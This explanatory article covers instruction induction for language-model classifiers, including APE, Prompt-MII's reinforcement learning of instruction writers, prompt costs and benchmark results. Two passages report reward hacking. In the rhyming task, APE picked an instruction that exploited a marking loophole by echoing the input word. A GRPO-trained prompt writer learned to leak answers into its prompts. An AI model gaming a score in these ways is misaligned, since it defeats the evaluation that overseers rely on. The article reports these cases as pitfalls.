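# Instruction induction: turning labelled examples into written guidelines for a language model classifier

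## What an induced instruction is

Instruction induction is a method for adapting a large language model to a classification task. A language model reads inputs that people have already labelled, such as support messages marked "urgent" or "routine", and writes a short guideline in ordinary language for telling the classes apart. The same model, or a different one, then classifies new inputs with the guideline, but not the examples, in its prompt (the text a model receives before it answers). Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Instruction Induction*.

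An induced instruction resembles the codebook that a research team gives to human annotators. The team usually writes the codebook first, and the annotators then use it to label the data. Induction starts with the labels and works back to a codebook that could have produced them.

### Instruction, demonstrations and weights

The labelled examples form a set S of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an input and y its correct class. An *inducing model* G takes S and writes an instruction I. An *executing model* M takes I and a new input x and returns a predicted class ŷ. The prompt given to G, called the *meta-prompt*, contains the examples and a request for an instruction. One meta-prompt in *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the instruction should explain each label, give decision rules that cover unseen inputs, and warn about tricky cases, as if written for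 a human annotator.

The method has two established alternatives. *In-context learning* puts the labelled examples, called *demonstrations*, in M's prompt and leaves the model's weights, θ (the numbers that determine its behaviour), unchanged. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the model further on S, so the prompt then needs neither examples nor a guideline.

| Method | One-off step | Step for every new input |
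|---|---|---|
| Instruction induction | I = G(S) | ŷ = M(I, x) |
| In-context learning | none | ŷ = M(S, x) |
| Fine-tuning | θ′ = Train(θ, S) | ŷ = M with weights θ′, applied to x |

The inputs can also be images. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) examines whether written demonstrations can replace labelled pictures in the prompt.

The practical differences come from what is left of S when a new input arrives. Fine-tuning leaves only numbers. A common form, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original model and trains a small add-on for it. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, *Heirloom* (2026) reports an add-on of 17.4 million numbers, or 35 megabytes. Nobody can open that file and find the place that sends refund requests to the wrong class, so fixing the error takes more training. The file also doesn't fit another model. In the upgrades that *Heirloom* examines, the newer model has fewer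 layers, most of them of a different type, and a different vocabulary, so the old add-on can't be attached to it. OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models, and from 6 January 2027 even its existing customers can no longer start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs.

Demonstrations keep everything in the original examples, including typing errors, customers' names and any wrong labels. A person can read them, correct a label, drop an example, or paste them all into any model with a large enough context window. But the rule behind the labels isn't written down, so the executing model has to infer it again for each input, and it outputs only the class. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) draws much the same contrast between implicit prediction from demonstrations and induction, which produces an explicit account of the task.

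An induced instruction contains only claims about the classes. A support manager with no training in machine learning can read it, object to a sentence and change that sentence. Because it is text, it can also be given to a different model, though it may be less accurate there. Xiao and colleagues trained separate inducing models for a Llama and a Qwen executing model, then swapped them. With 20 labelled examples per task, Qwen scored 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 1 with instructions from its own inducing model and 0.438 with instructions from Llama's. Llama's score fell from 0.433 with its own inducing model to 0.353 with Qwen's.

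Studies of prompt optimisation, the automatic search for a prompt that scores better on labelled data, are just as mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts among eleven models on a test of logical inference and found an average change in accuracy of −1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers helped and 16 hurt. A prompt fitted to one model's mistakes probably transfers less well than a plain description of the classes, but it is sensible to score either one again on the new model before relying on it.

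### What counts as a good instruction

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, state the goal as an optimisation problem. In the notation above:

I* = argmax over I of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ score( M(I, x), y ) ]

The score is 1 if the predicted class matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. E is the expected value over input-class pairs from the source the classifier will serve. The best instruction, I*, is therefore the one with the highest expected accuracy on inputs M has not seen. Because this accuracy depends on M, the model that executes the instruction, the best instruction for one model may not be the best for another.

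Nobody can compute that expectation, since it covers messages that customers have not yet sent. Scoring I on S would be nearly worthless, because an instruction that only listed the labelled examples could score perfectly on them without helping to classify any other message. The usual solution is to withhold some labelled examples from the inducing model and average the score over them. Honovich and colleagues call this average *execution accuracy* when the executing model's prompt contains the instruction but no demonstrations.

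A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of an instruction's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 80%, the score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on 200 held-out examples and about 9 on 20. Choosing the highest scorer among several candidates makes its score a less reliable estimate. If thirty instructions are each truly 80% accurate, with independent errors, and each is scored on 20 examples, the highest score will be 95% or more nearly nine times in ten. Estimating the chosen instruction's accuracy therefore requires a further set of unused examples.

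Accuracy can overstate how well a classifier works. If 90 of 100 messages are routine and 10 are urgent, a classifier that labels everything routine is 90% accurate but finds no urgent messages. The F1 score for a class combines *precision* (of the messages given that label, the share that should have it) and *recall* (of the messages that should have that label, the share that get it), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this example, it is 0.95 for "routine" and 0 for "urgent". *Macro-F1* is the plain average over classes, here 0.47, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The Llama and Qwen figures above use macro-F1.

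A third measure, *AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies when the classifier gives each message an urgency score rather than a label. It is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message scores higher than a randomly chosen routine one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC does not depend on the cut-off between the classes, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC and still mislabel many messages if its cut-off is too high or too low.

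### Six messages and two instructions

Here is an invented training set, small enough to check by eye.

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| I was charged twice this month. | urgent |
| Your invoice lists a plan I never bought. | urgent |
| The renewal took $90 from my card after I cancelled. | urgent |
| How do I change my profile picture? | routine |
| Is there a dark mode in the app? | routine |
| Where can I find the export button? | routine |

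An inducing model might write a billing instruction: "Label a message urgent if it concerns payments or invoices, and routine otherwise." It might equally write a fault instruction: "Label a message urgent if it reports that something has gone wrong, and routine if it only asks how to do something." Both get all six right. Now a seventh message arrives: "The app crashes whenever I open a report." It is routine under the billing instruction and urgent under the fault instruction, and nothing in the six examples settles which is correct. (They also fit a sillier rule, on which a message is urgent unless it ends in a question mark.)

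Once the inducing model has written an instruction based on billing, the executing model receives only a sentence about payments. The instruction omits the fact that all three urgent messages were also complaints about errors, which would still be in the prompt if it contained the demonstrations.

Given demonstrations instead, the executing model could still get the seventh message wrong. It would have to follow one reading, and which one would depend on its *model prior*, meaning the tendencies it already has on such tasks. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured this on two versions of GPT-3. They chose 16 demonstrations that fitted two rules equally well, then tested the model on 1,200 inputs where the rules disagreed. On reviews, both versions mostly followed sentiment over features such as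 length or final punctuation, but neither showed a clear preference on toxic comments.

Si and colleagues also tried adding a written instruction that named the less standard of the two rules. In the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, agreement with that rule rose from 30.5% to 54.7% on average; in the original GPT-3 it fell slightly. Both models are obsolete and the exact figures matter little now, but the experiment shows that a prior can persist despite an explicit rule, so writing the right instruction may not be enough. Writing the instruction does make the guess visible. The manager who reads "payments or invoices" can point out that crashes are urgent too before the classifier sorts any messages.

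More examples often help, but only if the competing rules disagree on some share of the inputs, as Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) state in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. If a wrong rule matches the right one on 90% of inputs, it fits six random examples with probability 0.9⁶, about 53%, and fifty with probability 0.5%. If it matches on 99%, it still fits fifty examples 61% of the time. If the archive contains only billing complaints and how-to questions, the two instructions above agree on all of it. More examples from that archive will never separate them, and both will score perfectly on a held-out set drawn from it. Separating them takes a labelled example of another kind, such as a crash report.

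Honovich and colleagues noted that an example can fit more than one instruction. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the instruction could be to list the words containing a T or the words of three letters. Five demonstrations usually resolved the ambiguity in their simple tasks, but the researchers expected detailed annotation guidelines to be harder to infer.

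An inducing model may also be unable to put some distinctions into usable words, however many examples it gets. Spangher and colleagues had one model label texts by a given criterion and a second model write a prompt from the labels; the first model then applied that prompt to held-out texts. Of 1,270 criteria, 321 were conveyed as well as simple rules that a program can check, and 884 were still improving as models grew more capable. The remaining 65 levelled off below that standard. They tended to involve identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes, and tripling the labelled items from 30 to 90 made no difference. In a separate trial on 449 criteria, adding four labelled examples to the prompt beside the definition barely helped either, so showing the model examples doesn't seem to be much of a remedy. The limit seems to lie in the models rather than in language itself, because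 Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria, and people agreed moderately or highly in 76% of those cases.

### What the prompt costs

Providers charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. Fifty examples of 200 tokens each make a prompt of 10,000 tokens, compared with perhaps 300 for an instruction. Over 100,000 classifications, the examples use a billion tokens and the instruction 30 million. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in that range, at $0.10 per million input tokens, so the examples cost $100 and the instruction $3. The new messages add $2 either way if each is 200 tokens long. Writing the instruction costs about a tenth of a cent on Luna if one attempt is enough, since the model reads the examples once and produces 300 tokens.

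Caching narrows the gap. A model turns the tokens of a prompt into intermediate results before it answers, and when thousands of requests begin with the same text, the provider can save those results and reuse them. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the shared text and, on most of its recent models, a tenth of the normal price each time a request reuses it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists similar terms, with reuse costing as little as a fortieth of the normal price on the most expensive models. But each provider sets a minimum length, 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and 512 on Anthropic's, so the long block of examples can be cached but the 300-token instruction is too short.

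The table gives the cost of the repeated text over 100,000 classifications. It excludes the first write to the cache, which costs at most ten cents.

| Executing model | Examples, uncached | Examples, cached | Instruction, 300 tokens | Instruction, lengthened to the minimum and cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $100 | $10 | $3 | $1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $100 | $10 | $3 | $0.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2,000 | $100 | $60 | $10.24 |
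| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8,000 | $200 | $240 | $10.24 |

On Luna and Haiku, the 33-fold cost difference between the fifty examples and the short instruction shrinks to about threefold. On Fable 5.2 it reverses, and the fifty examples become cheaper. Lengthening the instruction can lower its cost. OpenAI calculates that, at its usual rates and over many requests, any repeated opening of more than about 102 tokens is cheaper when padded to 1,024. The padding can be useful text, as in OpenAI's example of an automated judge of customer satisfaction, whose prompt combines a grading rubric with just enough labelled examples to reach the 1,024-token minimum.

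All of this assumes that each request arrives before the cache expires. If 100,000 messages are spread evenly over a year, one arrives every 5.3 minutes, just too late for Anthropic's default cache lifetime of five minutes. Anthropic would then charge the storage price on every request, and the examples would cost $125 on Haiku, more than with no cache. A one-hour lifetime has a higher price for the initial write but brings the total back to about $10.

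## The first tests on 24 tasks

As far as Honovich and colleagues knew in May 2022, earlier work on in-context learning had tested only whether a model could carry out a task after seeing demonstrations, not whether it could describe the task. They put together 24 small tasks to test this. Most involve producing an answer rather than classifying the input, such as writing the plural of a noun, extracting a word's second letter, adding two numbers, translating a word into German or making a sentence more formal. Only three have a fixed set of class labels. The researchers wanted to study induction "under lab conditions", so they chose tasks with simple instructions and left complicated ones for later.

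### The "friend" prompt and two ways of scoring

Each task has two separate pools of input-output pairs. The model wrote instructions from pairs in the *induce set*, and the researchers scored them on the *execute set*, which usually has 100 pairs. For each attempt, the researchers drew five pairs at random from the induce set and put them in a meta-prompt worded as a puzzle. The prompt began with "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", followed by a statement that the friend had written an output for each input, then the pairs. It ended with "The instruction was", and the model completed the sentence. The researchers had shown several versions of the prompt to people and kept the one those people found clearest.

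Each inducing model wrote 100 instructions per task, each from a fresh draw of five pairs. Every instruction was tested on the execute set, for a total of about 10,000 predictions per task for each model. The reported score is the average over all 100 instructions, so one excellent instruction among 99 poor ones raises it very little.

People also wrote instructions from the same kind of prompt. One group of college graduates wrote ten per task, and the researchers removed the incorrect ones to form a *gold* set. A second group, the *control* annotators, provided the human baseline, which kept the incorrect instructions.

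The first of the two metrics, BERTScore, uses a language model to measure how close an instruction's wording is to the nearest gold instruction. Unrelated sentences score around zero. Honovich and colleagues introduced the second metric, execution accuracy, in this paper. They defined a correct instruction as one that would guide a person to the expected output, and used a model in place of the person. That model was always the largest InstructGPT, a 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

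The inducing models were four sizes of the original GPT-3 and four of InstructGPT.

| Who wrote the instructions | BERTScore | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | −7.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci (largest) | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| InstructGPT Ada | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| InstructGPT Babbage | −0.5 | 3.8 |
| InstructGPT Curie | 10.7 | 8.8 |
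| InstructGPT DaVinci | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| Control annotators | 60.0 | 66.4 |

The largest InstructGPT scored 43.6 on execution accuracy, which is 65.7% of the human score of 66.4. The largest GPT-3 reached only 9.8% of the human score, and all the other models also scored below 10 on execution accuracy. Size alone didn't help, since the largest GPT-3 did slightly worse than the next size down. Instruction training alone didn't help either, since the three smaller InstructGPT models did about as badly as their counterparts without that training. Honovich and colleagues concluded that a model had to be both large and trained to follow instructions.

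That threshold has since fallen a long way. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had models write instructions from three example questions without answers, which is harder than working from labelled examples. On 23 reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights scored 86.0% with its own instructions and 82.1% with only a short phrase naming the task. The 8-billion version scored 59.5% with its own instructions, lower than the 62.0% it scored with the short phrase. Both models date from 2024.

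The human score of 66.4 looks low for tasks this easy, but the annotators aren't the main reason. Averaged over the 24 tasks, about 92% of their control instructions were correct. The exception was picking the larger of two animals, where only two people in five worked out the rule. Most of the missing points must come from InstructGPT failing to carry out good instructions, or from strict marking that rejects reasonable synonyms. The same model executed both sets of instructions, so its failures lowered both of the scores behind the "65.7% of human performance" figure.

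### Right answers from wrong instructions

The instructions are more revealing than the averages. For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's attempts were "Reverse the input" and 11% were "Reverse the word". The executing model took these literally and spelled the words backwards, though a charitable reader might take them to mean reversing the meaning. For turning active sentences into passive ones, 98% of the instructions were only to swap the subject and object, so "The authors supported the scientist" became "The scientist supported the authors".

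Execution accuracy correctly penalised both of those errors. But on the passive task, GPT-3 scored higher than InstructGPT with instructions unrelated to the task. In 24% of its attempts it wrote "The friend wrote the following output:", which, for unclear reasons, often led the executing model to rephrase sentences in the passive. A milder case occurred on the plural task, where about a quarter of InstructGPT's instructions said to add an "s" to each word. That rule is wrong for "life", yet the executing model still answered "lives", because it had already learned English plurals and the instruction only had to indicate the task.

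So a good score shows that an instruction works with a particular model, but not that it states the rule. This matters if a support manager is going to read the instruction and treat it as the policy. *Beyond Prediction* checks the parts of a recovered concept directly against the target concept, with no execution step, but this requires someone to know the target in advance. BERTScore, the 2022 attempt at such a comparison, gives credit to empty sentences like "Write an output for every input" because they resemble an instruction in form.

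The wording of the meta-prompt also mattered somewhat. Honovich and colleagues tried four versions on five tasks, with five attempts each, and judged the instructions by eye. The original produced 15 correct instructions out of 25, and calling the friend Bob produced 16. A plain request produced 18 when placed after the examples but only 10 when placed before them. None of the four versions produced a correct instruction for the passive task. With 25 attempts per version, the difference between 15 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

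Honovich and colleagues' hot-coffee example fits both a rule about three-letter words and a rule about words containing a T, but only because these are the same words in that sentence. One more pair containing "cup" or "late" would show which rule is right. Detailed annotation guidelines need far more pairs, since a guideline with a dozen exceptions takes at least a dozen examples to show each exception once. They suspected that more demonstrations would help there, but didn't test it.

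They also acknowledged a possible bias, since InstructGPT both wrote and executed the instructions and might have done better with its own phrasing than with another model's. They kept this setup because no other model followed instructions as well in preliminary trials.

### Proposing many instructions and keeping the best

An average over 100 attempts is a fair measure of a model's ability, but someone who needs a classifier would write several instructions and keep the one that works best. In November 2022, Zhou and colleagues turned this into a procedure called the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). In the notation of the previous section, it runs as follows.

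1. **Propose.** The inducing model G writes a pool of candidate instructions, 50 by default, from a few labelled pairs. The "friend" prompt serves for models that can only continue a text. For models that can fill a gap, a second template leaves the gap after "I instructed my friend to", so that the instruction comes before the examples.
2. **Score.** The executing model M tries each candidate I on a small random batch B of training pairs. The candidate's score is its execution accuracy on the batch, (1/|B|) Σ score(M(I, x), y).
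3. **Filter.** Low scorers drop out. The others face a fresh batch, which updates their running average, and this repeats until a few remain. Only those get a score on the whole training set.
4. **Resample, if wanted.** A model receives each surviving instruction with the request to "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning". The variants then go back to step 2.

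APE returns the candidate with the highest score on the training data. Filtering out weak candidates early saves computation. Testing 50 candidates on 100 pairs takes 5,000 executions, while testing all 50 on ten pairs and then only the best ten on the other 90 takes 1,400.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a finer score, the log probability that M assigns to the correct answer, which distinguishes near misses from answers that are far off. Execution accuracy tracked performance on test data better, so they kept it as the default. Resampling improved the pool as a whole for about three rounds, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, and they left this step out of their standard version. The main results therefore come from proposing instructions and choosing among them, without refining them.

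### What the choice added

APE beat the single-attempt method on all 24 tasks. InstructGPT again wrote and executed the instructions. APE's best instructions averaged 80% across the tasks (calculated from the published scores), compared with 43.6% for Honovich and colleagues. The true gain is smaller because Zhou and colleagues chose the best instructions by their test scores. On sentence similarity, for example, the best instruction scored 36%, while APE's mean was 25.6%.

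Choosing among candidates helps so much because only one of them has to be good. If a model writes a correct instruction in one attempt out of ten, a pool of 50 independent attempts contains at least one correct instruction 99.5% of the time. If it succeeds in only one attempt out of fifty, the pool still contains one 64% of the time. For antonyms, where most single attempts had produced instructions to reverse the word, APE found an instruction to write the opposite of the word given, and it scored 83%. For the passive task, APE found an instruction that mentioned the passive voice and the word "by", and it scored 100%.

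Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased the pool from 4 candidates to 128, though the gains shrank each time, and it reached the human level at 64. Choosing among candidates improved the results of all eight sizes and versions of GPT-3, since even a weak model occasionally produces a usable instruction. The cheaper models cost more to use this way because they tended to write instructions that ran up to the 50-token limit, and InstructGPT had to process all of that text every time it scored a candidate.

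Zhou and colleagues summarise the 24 tasks by an interquartile mean, the average that remains after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores. It was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the gold human instructions. They also report human-level performance or better on all 24 tasks, which is a little generous. An earlier configuration had reached that level on 19. They then found better settings and reran the other five, but APE still trailed the human instructions on three of those, by a point or less. It's fair to say that APE, which tested 50 instructions, roughly matched people who had each written one without such testing.

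APE optimises for whatever earns a high score, as the rhyming task shows. The marking scheme accepted any word in the input's rhyme group, including the input itself. An instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55%, but APE chose an instruction to return the same word with a capital letter, which scored 100%. Four of the five instructions that survived filtering used this loophole. When the researchers added real rhymes to the prompt as demonstrations, the chosen instruction's accuracy fell to 3%. The flaw is obvious on reading the instruction, which is a reason to read the chosen instruction before using it.

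Chance also affects the results. *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (2024) reports three reruns of APE in which accuracy on the second-letter task averaged 74.7%, with a standard error of 20.3 points.

APE's experiments also bear on the suspected bias towards a model's own phrasing. On six of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues had other models propose the candidates, which InstructGPT then scored and executed. Candidates from two of these models, OpenAI's Codex and Meta's OPT-175B, did nearly as well as InstructGPT's own, though some of OPT's instructions had examples copied into them. But accuracy dropped sharply when the original GPT-3 used the instructions chosen by InstructGPT, and it also dropped when InstructGPT used those chosen by GPT-3. Which model writes the candidates seems to matter little, provided that the model that scores them is the one that will use them.

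The instructions GPT-3 wrote that worked best on GPT-3 itself were strange. One for film reviews asked for a reaction to *Julie & Julia*, then continued with several labelled reviews, and it scored 91%. In effect, GPT-3 had put demonstrations in the instruction, and execution accuracy doesn't distinguish an instruction that contains demonstrations from one that only describes the task.

### The three tasks with class labels

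Three of the 24 tasks are relevant to classification. In *sentiment analysis* the input is a short sentence from a film review and the label is positive or negative. In *word in context* the input is a word and two sentences, such as "Approach a task" and "To approach the city", and the label indicates whether the word has the same meaning in both. In *sentence similarity* the model rates two sentences on a six-point scale from "0 - definitely not" to "5 - perfectly".

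People could usually infer these tasks from five examples. All five control annotators described the sentiment task correctly, and four of the five did so for each of the other tasks. Honovich and colleagues also found that InstructGPT wrote accurate instructions for sentence similarity, commonly to rate the two sentences from 0 to 5. The execution score for these instructions was close to the human score.

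That is less impressive than it sounds, because the human score was very low. Judging by the differences that Zhou and colleagues report, the gold instructions, which the 2022 researchers had verified by hand, scored only about 27% on sentence similarity. Picking one of the six labels at random would score 17%. On this task, the inducing model wrote a usable instruction, but the executing model couldn't apply it.

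Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, later reran APE on the same 24 tasks with a small modern model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three labelled examples to write the candidate instructions and three to choose among them. The average score was 60%. On word in context, the chosen instruction scored 8%, although guessing between the two labels would get 50%. Most of the model's answers were presumably in a form that the marking didn't accept, since random mistakes about meaning wouldn't produce a score so far below chance. Zhou and Ou's own method, which edits a prompt word by word, raised the score to 34% with a prompt that told the model to type "same".

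The table puts these results beside InstructGPT's accuracy with five demonstrations and no instruction.

| Task | Labels | Five demonstrations, InstructGPT | Best APE instruction, InstructGPT | APE instruction, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| Word in context | 2 | 61% | 62% | 8% |
| Sentence similarity | 6 | 15% | 36% | 7% |

Every method did well on sentiment, with demonstrations slightly ahead of the best instruction. Even vague instructions could work well. GLM-130B, which otherwise wrote poor instructions, proposed "give them either positive or negative", and InstructGPT scored 88% when following it. InstructGPT could already recognise positive reviews and needed only the names of the labels. On the word-in-context task, both demonstrations and instructions were barely better than guessing.

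Sentence similarity is the only case where the instruction clearly beat the demonstrations, even though that instruction was wrong. It assigned "definitely not" to 1 instead of 0, left out "5 - perfectly", and broke off mid-sentence. This is partly because five examples can't show all six labels, so any model writing the instruction has to guess at least one.

More elaborate searches produced much the same pattern. *Promptbreeder* (2023), which evolves prompts over many generations, matched or beat APE on 21 of the 24 tasks, with demonstrations allowed in the prompt. *SEE* (2024) compared APE, Promptbreeder and a third method. Every sentiment score was 93% or 94%, while the best sentence-similarity score was 56%, again with demonstrations in the prompt.

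APE's interquartile mean largely hides these results because it leaves out the bottom quarter of tasks. Word in context and sentence similarity both fall in that quarter when tasks are ranked by the score of their best instruction.

Zhou and colleagues also tried 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, many of which do involve choosing between labels. APE matched or beat the standard human prompt on 17 of them, but in several of its wins both scores were very low. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a human expert, APE scored 4 and the human prompt 2 at telling which of two sentences is sarcastic. APE did worse than the human prompt at detecting logical fallacies, scoring 12 against 24.

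### One-sentence answers and disputed boundaries

Almost every task in the 2022 benchmark can be correctly described in one sentence, because the researchers chose the tasks that way. In many cases they started with the rule and made the examples from it, so induction on those examples recovers a rule they already knew. For instance, a program generated the plurals, and the addition examples cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

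The labels in a support team's archive weren't produced by following a one-sentence instruction. Several people labelled it over several years, one of them thought every refund request was urgent, and the policy changed in the spring. There may be no short rule that reproduces the labels, and a good instruction would have to specify what to do in the cases where the labellers disagreed. None of the 24 tasks tests whether a model can write an instruction for labels like these. Sentence similarity comes closest, because its labels are finer-grained scores rounded to whole numbers. A pair at 3.4 becomes a 3 and a pair at 3.6 becomes a 4, and no instruction about similar meaning will specify where that line falls. Sentence similarity was also among the tasks with the lowest scores.

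The inputs were easy in other ways. For the three tasks with class labels, Honovich and colleagues discarded sentences of more than ten words. For the two tasks with two labels, they made sure every set of five demonstrations contained at least two examples of each label. Real messages are longer, and a rare class may not appear in five random examples. Zhou and colleagues similarly filtered BIG-Bench, keeping only tasks with a clear human-written instruction that covered every example. They excluded tasks that needed specialised knowledge or that they couldn't solve within an hour. One excluded task was judging whether an action is morally permissible, which is much closer to content moderation than finding a word's second letter is.

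Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) further object, in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, that a model can solve tasks like these from memorised knowledge. Antonyms, plurals and film reviews are common in the text that language models learn from. Given "won" and "lost", a model only needs to recognise a familiar relation and name it. A company's private meaning of "urgent" has no familiar name, so the instruction has to spell it out. The objection doesn't invalidate the 2022 results, but it means they are better evidence of models recognising known concepts than of models learning new ones.

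The easier tasks soon stopped distinguishing between methods. APE's best instructions scored 100% on seven of the 24, and *InstructZero* (2023) reported perfect scores for APE on listing letters and adding numbers when ChatGPT executed the instructions. APE also limited each instruction to 50 tokens, which left little room for more than a sentence. A task with six labels would have about eight tokens for each, enough to name a class but not to define its boundaries.

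## A model trained to write instructions

APE starts from scratch on every task. It may try 50 instructions for sorting support messages, but nothing it finds helps with the next task. Xiao and colleagues instead trained the model that writes the instructions. They trained it on thousands of classification datasets so that it could read examples from an unfamiliar dataset and write a good instruction in one attempt. They called the method Prompt-MII, for "meta-learning instruction induction". They released it in October 2025 and published a version with further checks at the ICLR conference in 2026.

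### Datasets, models and reward

Xiao and colleagues collected more than 7,000 text classification datasets from Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find the columns with the inputs and labels, and discarded any dataset in which more than half the labels were unique. They trained on 3,430 of the remaining 3,811 datasets and set aside the other 381, from which they later drew 90 for the final test.

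The 90 test datasets are much messier than the 24 tasks of 2022. They include Yoruba sentiment, Brazilian court decisions and the prices of Louis Vuitton products in Russia. The number of labels ranges from two to hundreds, and no dataset comes with a correct instruction.

The experiment used two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each run, one copy of the model wrote the instructions and a second copy carried them out. Training changed only the first copy, so scores could rise only if the instructions suited the second copy better.

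Each model had its own meta-prompt. Llama's calls for an instruction that describes the task "in a way that generalizes to new inputs" and points out useful clues. Qwen's is the longer version, written as if for a human annotator. For every method they compared, the researchers then added the same line to the instructions, listing the permitted labels and telling the executing model to return nothing else. This makes it less likely that a method lost points through badly formatted answers, as Qwen probably did on the word-in-context task.

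The reward for an instruction is the executing model's macro-F1 on 20 labelled examples that the inducing model hasn't seen. With this reward, nobody has to write reference instructions for the inducing model to imitate.

### Learning from groups of five

The training algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

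1. The program draws between 5 and 50 labelled examples from one dataset and puts them in the meta-prompt.
2. The inducing model writes five instructions from that meta-prompt. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The frozen executing model classifies the same 20 held-out examples with each instruction, which gives each one a reward R.
4. The program subtracts the average reward of the five from each R. The result is the instruction's *advantage*, A.
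5. The algorithm adjusts the inducing model's weights so that instructions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the five rewards are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. Their average is 0.42, so the best instruction has an advantage of +0.18 and the worst −0.12. If all five had scored 0.90 on an easy dataset, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that group. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it needs less memory, as Batorski and Swoboda explain in *GPS* (2025).

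The adjustment has limits. Let r be an instruction's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Training maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.4) × A )

where "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.4. Making a good instruction more than 1.4 times as likely earns nothing extra, and neither does making a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. This keeps one lucky score from changing the model too much. Xiao and colleagues set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one to encourage exploration, since a good but unusual instruction can then gain ground faster.

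Each update used 64 meta-prompts, 320 instructions and 6,400 classifications. Training took about 48 hours per model on eight H100 GPUs, with four more running the executing model.

Rewards based on only 20 examples are noisy. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, studied when this kind of training works despite the noise. They divided the variation in scores into real differences between prompts and chance differences between responses. Training raised the score on a test of following precise instructions, where the real differences were larger, but the score stayed flat on competition mathematics, where the chance differences were larger. Adding questions shrank the real differences, because different questions favoured different prompts. Gao and colleagues didn't test ordinary classification, but it is probably more like the instruction-following test, since a correct definition of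 a label should help with every input that the label might apply to.

The inducing model also must not see the inputs that determine its reward. Batorski and Swoboda used GRPO to train a model that writes a separate prompt for each input, and found that it could learn to put the answer in the prompt. They needed a penalty or a change to the scoring to prevent this. Prompt-MII avoids the problem because its inducing model never sees the 20 scored examples.

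### Twenty examples against a hundred

For the final test, Xiao and colleagues drew 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples from each of the 90 datasets and scored every method on 200 others. Each cell below gives the average macro-F1, followed by the average prompt length in tokens.

| Model and method | 5 examples | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, demonstrations | 0.347 / 2,451 | 0.385 / 3,594 | 0.406 / 5,177 | 0.424 / 8,206 | 0.430 / 11,531 |
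| Llama, instruction before training | 0.316 / 709 | 0.329 / 702 | 0.343 / 709 | 0.354 / 710 | 0.336 / 715 |
| Llama, instruction after training | 0.388 / 873 | 0.415 / 891 | 0.433 / 901 | 0.416 / 965 | 0.405 / 956 |
| Qwen, demonstrations | 0.363 / 2,597 | 0.403 / 3,765 | 0.431 / 5,390 | 0.463 / 8,539 | 0.482 / 12,027 |
| Qwen, instruction before training | 0.369 / 1,541 | 0.390 / 1,481 | 0.383 / 1,574 | 0.387 / 1,538 | 0.371 / 1,609 |
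| Qwen, instruction after training | 0.409 / 1,523 | 0.434 / 1,677 | 0.441 / 1,807 | 0.432 / 1,774 | 0.424 / 1,737 |

A prompt containing only the names of the labels scored 0.253 on Llama and 0.303 on Qwen. It still averaged more than 500 tokens because some datasets have many labels.

Training raised the score at every number of examples on both models. The main claim is that the instructions match in-context learning, and the Llama results support it. An instruction written from 20 examples scored 0.433, compared with 0.430 for 100 demonstrations, and used 12.8 times fewer tokens. The instruction scored higher on 52.2% of datasets and the demonstrations on 45.6%.

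But this comparison uses the instructions' best result from five settings. Giving all 100 labelled examples to the trained Llama would result in a score of 0.405, significantly worse than using them as demonstrations.

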